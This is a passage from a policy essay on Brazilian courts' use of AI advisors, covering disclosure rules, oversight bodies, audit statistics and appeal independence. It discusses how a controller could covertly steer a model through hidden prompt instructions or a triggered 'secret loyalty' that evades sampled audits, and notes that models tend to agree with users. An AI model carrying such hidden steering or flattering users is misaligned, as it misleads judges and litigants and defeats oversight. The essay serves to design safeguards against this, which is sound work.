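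The judge could still ask ChatGPT to summarise the public parts of the file, and the summary might omit the company's best argument. The resolution classes preparatory tasks as low-risk even when they feed into high-risk ones. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* that decisive stages of judging still escape control, and summaries seem a good example.

The Brazilian rules also classify software that detects departures from a court's usual decisions as low-risk, if the court uses it for internal support and to make case law uniform. In China, similar software alerts a judge's superiors. The Brazilian rules require human evaluation, but they do not specify who may see the results, and that determines whether the software informs a judge or puts pressure on one.

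### What litigants learn

Judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically. In November 2026, the school for judges in Rio de Janeiro published a manual explaining that judges can use AI in almost every stage of preparing a decision without expressly telling the parties (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*).

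Only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Others may disclose it sometimes.

Letting judges decide whether to disclose their use of AI has some merit. Judges do not normally announce that a clerk wrote the first draft, and a notice in every judgment could lead losing parties to appeal over the software instead of the law. The resolution itself says that transparency should not harm the credibility of decisions. But a clerk works for one judge, and no outside company can change a clerk's views overnight. The court in *Hann-Invest* also objected to influence that the parties could neither see nor answer, and they cannot answer what is recorded only in a confidential log.

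The bar association has better access than an individual litigant. It can see audit reports and the settings of AI tools for as long as the tools are in use. The association can also ask the national committee to consider an audit if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights. "Settings" could include the system prompt, though this is not stated in the resolution.

### The judiciary as controller

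The CNJ is a constitutional body that coordinates the courts but decides no cases. It oversees their administration and finances and hears complaints against judges (*Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2026). Edson Fachin heads both the CNJ and the Supreme Court, and has publicly defended the courts' use of AI (Brasil 247, *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário*, 2026).

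A national committee supervises the tools. It can change a tool's risk category, order an audit, or restrict the use of a commercial model. Under the 2025 text, the Council's president appointed the committee's members. Members from the Council, the courts, the judicial schools and the judges' associations could vote, while lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society could only speak. The Council could reverse the committee's decisions or take them over. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amended the article on the committee, and Fachin later issued the committee's internal rules.

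Judges therefore have control, but it is concentrated among those at the top. A Council president who wanted to steer a tool would also lead the body that handles complaints against judges who resisted. In Hungary, the same few people controlled both careers and workloads, which made each means of pressure more effective. None of the works cited here reports that anyone has steered a Brazilian tool, and the variety of tools would make it hard to steer them all.

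The executive also retains some influence. Brazil's president appoints Supreme Court justices with the Senate's approval, and the justice who presides over that court also presides over the Council. The Council does not supervise the Supreme Court, so that court, which hears the most political cases, is largely responsible for its own tools.

Foreign governments could also exert pressure, because many judges use American models. The resolution lists threats to national sovereignty among the risks of generative AI. Contracts must require technology companies to obey Brazilian law and court rulings, and let the court end the contract if they do not. These terms would help a court leave a supplier that openly defied it, but would do much less against one that quietly changed a model at its own government's request.

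### One platform or free choice

Popotas prefers one official platform to letting judges choose their own tools, partly for reasons of equality. If judges choose, two identical cases may turn out differently because one judge has a better tool. Rich courts can afford better tools than poor ones, and some judges are better at using AI than others. A judge who pastes a file into a private chatbot may also expose confidential documents.

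A court system that buys AI tools centrally can insist on terms no single judge could obtain. Popotas wants contracts that let courts audit the algorithms and make suppliers liable for defects that cause miscarriages of justice. He also suggests reassessing cases decided using a faulty dataset. A court would first need to know which cases were affected, which would be very hard to find out if judges had used private accounts.

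The case for letting judges choose their own AI tools starts from their existing freedom to decide how to research a question, including which commentary to read first. Popotas acknowledges this discretion but argues that AI makes it dangerous. Free choice also produces useful experiments, such as the Amazonas tool. Official tools are not automatically safer. The Canadian Judicial Council, whose guidelines Popotas recommends as a model, warns that relying too much on private AI could undermine independence, even when the AI is publicly funded.

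Using several independent suppliers limits the damage that any one controller can do. In the invented country with 2,000 judges, steering a single platform that all of them use changes 1,800 decisions a year. If the judges are split equally among four independent suppliers, steering one of them changes 450.

If each of the four suppliers is as likely to be steered as the single platform would be, using four does not reduce the expected number of changed decisions, because there are four chances of 450 being changed. It makes a large number of changed decisions less likely and a smaller number more likely. The greater advantage of using several suppliers is that investigators can compare the suspect supplier's advice with that of the other three.

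So the choice depends on whether central control makes steering less likely, which comes back to who runs the platform and who audits it.

Judges in Brazil should preferably use AI tools that their court provides and monitors. They may take out a private subscription only if the court has no tool made for judicial work, and they must tell the court about it. The Council also discourages courts from building tools that duplicate one another. If courts start to follow this advice, they will save money, but more judges will use each remaining tool.

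### What international rules require

Satterthwaite's UN report recommends that the judiciary be in charge of adopting any technology that could affect its decisions. In Popotas's summary, the report also calls for courts to consider less risky solutions first, publish essential information about the systems they adopt, and preserve everyone's access to a human judge. UNESCO's guidelines for courts likewise call for human oversight and systems that can be audited.

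The most specific advice on drafting comes from *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI advisory board of the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). It suggests that the judge first settle the essential points of the decision and enter them in a template. The AI would then write the draft, and someone would check it against those points. If the judge skips the first step, the AI should refuse to respond.

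The board also wants the training data, model and system to be fully auditable, and it wants courts to supervise the project. It considers suppliers outside the EU difficult to use, particularly if they store data abroad or keep their systems secret. The risks it lists include forced use of AI and greater conformity in case law. The document is advisory, and few commercial models would meet its standard of openness.

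The EU's binding AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, but exempts purely administrative tools. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight. A court that uses one to help make a decision about a person must tell that person. This duty goes further than Brazil's optional disclosure, but it covers only natural persons, so a court would not have to tell the quarry company.

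These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. So a court buying a tool in late 2026 should write the same requirements into the contract instead of relying on the Act's timetable. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and suppliers of new general-purpose models have had to document those models since August 2025.

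### Seven safeguards against five conditions

No single safeguard weakens all five conditions for capture, and some strengthen one condition while weakening another. The entries below are matters of judgment. A dash means little or no effect, and "dependence" means how hard it is to do without the advisor.

| Safeguard | Reach | Reliance and pull | Steering | Concealment | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
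| Court control of purchasing | May grow | May grow | Moves from ministry to court leaders | – | May grow |
| Published system prompts | – | – | Harder through prompts | Weaker | – |
| Fixed versions with change logs | – | – | Slower | Weaker | Weaker, if old versions stay available |
| Outside audits | – | May grow | Riskier | Weaker | – |
| Several suppliers | Weaker | – | Needs more accomplices | Weaker | Weaker |
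| Right to ignore advice without giving reasons | – | Weaker | – | – | Weaker |
| First view recorded before consulting the model | – | Probably weaker | – | Weaker | Weaker |

Judges' organisations usually ask first for control of purchasing, which achieves the least of any safeguard on its own. Who chooses the supplier matters a great deal, but judges may also trust a tool more because their own institution approved it. If the judiciary's leaders control purchasing, they need to be subject to checks too.

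Publishing the system prompt is easy and would have exposed the hidden line about environmental reports, but it would not expose a bias from training. Litigants could study the prompt and write their pleadings to suit it, although lawyers already do this with judges' published opinions. As with Poland's lottery, outsiders would need proof that the courts were running the published version.

Brazilian courts must display each model's version and the date on which they last updated that information. They must update this information at least once a year, or whenever the model changes significantly. This helps, but someone can edit a prompt or re-rank a database of precedents without changing the model's version number. A useful log would record every change to the model, the prompt and the database, and who approved it. With fixed versions, however, a court may have to keep using a system with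 a known mistake until it has tested the correction.

### What an audit can find

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an update has shifted decisions in close cases from 50 to 55 per cent in the ministry's favour. The formula for the experiment with mock cases, with its constant rounded less roughly, gives the number of decisions needed before and after the update:

3.92 ÷ 0.05² = about 1,570 per group

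The figure of 3,140 decisions again assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the 5 per cent significance level. The invented country's judges consult the advisor in 36,000 close cases a year, so they would produce that many decisions in about a month. The real number needed would be higher because decisions by the same judge resemble each other. The courts could make the comparison fair by drawing lots to decide which of them receive the update first. Someone would also have to identify the close cases without knowing which version the judge had used.

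Auditors can test the advice more easily than the judgments. If reversing a recommendation changes the judge's decision in 10 cases out of 100, a controller would have to reverse the advice in half of all close cases to shift decisions by 5 percentage points. Fewer than 20 test cases per version of the model would usually reveal such a large change. An auditor can also give both versions the same cases and read every answer that differs. Honest updates should change some answers in each direction, while steering would mostly favour one side. Steering through a summary's emphasis would be harder to find, because the recommendation might stay the same or the model might not make one.

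An audit also misses steering that appears only in cases outside its sample. If the hidden instruction affects one close case in 500, a random sample of 1,570 will include about three of them, and there is a 4 per cent chance that it will include none. Even if the advice is reversed in all three, the overall result moves by only 0.2 percentage points. Adding test cases about the steering's likely beneficiaries would work better than enlarging the random sample, which would be expensive, though a secret loyalty could have a trigger that auditors never think of.

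A court could fill many of the gaps with real cases by storing judges' questions and the model's answers under seal, and letting auditors later put the same questions to a different model. Brazil's rules require a record that a judge used AI, but they also require the systems that courts buy to offer the option of not storing judges' questions, or of deleting them. This option protects litigants' privacy and the judge's deliberations, but using it could eliminate the only evidence of steering in a particular case. Keeping encrypted records for a limited period, with an independent body holding the key, would be a reasonable compromise.

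The choice of auditor matters as much as the audit method. In Brazil, a court or the national committee decides whether to submit a tool's published accounts to an outside audit. The bar can ask for an audit but cannot order one. If the judiciary's leadership were steering a tool, it would therefore be deciding whether to investigate itself. The executive would be in much the same position in the United States if it were steering one.

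### When the appeal court uses the same advisor

An appeal is supposed to catch the trial judge's mistakes. Suppose each court errs in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both go wrong in 1 per cent:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent

If they use the same advisor, a case that misleads one judge is more likely to mislead the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the rate is:

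0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.5 per cent

In 1,000 cases, the trial judges make 100 mistakes. If every case goes to appeal, the appeal judges correct 90 of them when their errors are independent of the trial judges' errors, and 45 when the errors are correlated. Neither court has become less accurate, so a study that measured each one separately would find nothing wrong.

Giving the appeal court an AI model from a different supplier should make its mistakes less correlated with the trial court's, but perhaps not by much. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from different suppliers, both gave the strict legal answer every time. Where that answer was a mistake, as legal realists would argue it sometimes was, a trial judge using one model and an appeal judge using the other would have received the same bad advice. One experiment cannot show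 how often this happens, but developers train their models on much of the same published text and use similar methods, so the models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

Variety should work better against deliberate steering. A hidden instruction in one company's product does not appear in a rival's, and Pradhan and colleagues found large differences between suppliers' models on policy questions. The exception is steering by a government with power over all the suppliers. Two tools sold under different brands may also share a base model. Brazil's rules help identify such cases, because a court that does not deposit a tool's source code must name the language models inside it, their versions and their suppliers. The appeal court could use that list to choose a tool with a different base model.

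The surest way to keep appeals independent would be for appeal judges to form their view without AI in a random sample of cases. If they reversed the trial court much more often in those cases than in others, the shared advisor would be a likely reason. Judges who handle 2,000 cases a year would need extra time to do this.

### Protecting the judge's first view

Under the CNJ's resolution, a judge is never bound by the AI's proposal and may always correct it. A right to ignore advice adds little if exercising that right is inconvenient, as in the Chinese courts that make judges justify to their leaders any departure from the software's advice. Judges should still explain their rulings to the parties, but they should not have to tell a superior why they disagreed with the software.

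Liability could undermine this right. Popotas warns that judges who fear being held responsible for a mistake may follow the AI to protect themselves. Brazil rightly makes the judge fully responsible for every decision, but a judge who errs after rejecting the AI's advice may look worse than one who makes the same mistake by following it. Disciplinary bodies could reduce this fear by refusing to treat the AI's advice as evidence of what the judge should have done.

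Recording a first view before consulting the model should make a judge harder to sway, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning first and the AI still influenced them. The record is valuable mainly because it lets the court measure the model's influence. If judges changed their minds after consulting the model in 8 per cent of close cases, and three-quarters of those changes favoured the ministry, the court would have a reason to investigate whether the cause was steering or honest advice that corrected a common mistake.

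A judge who asks the model for a second opinion should not show it their own first view, because some models tend to agree with their users. CEPEJ's template gives the AI the judge's conclusions, which makes sense for drafting but would be a poor way to test those conclusions.

The record also needs protection from the court's own leaders. A court president deciding whom to promote could use it to see how often each judge resisted the official tool. Researchers need only anonymous totals, so the court could have an outside body hold the individual records and publish the totals once a year.
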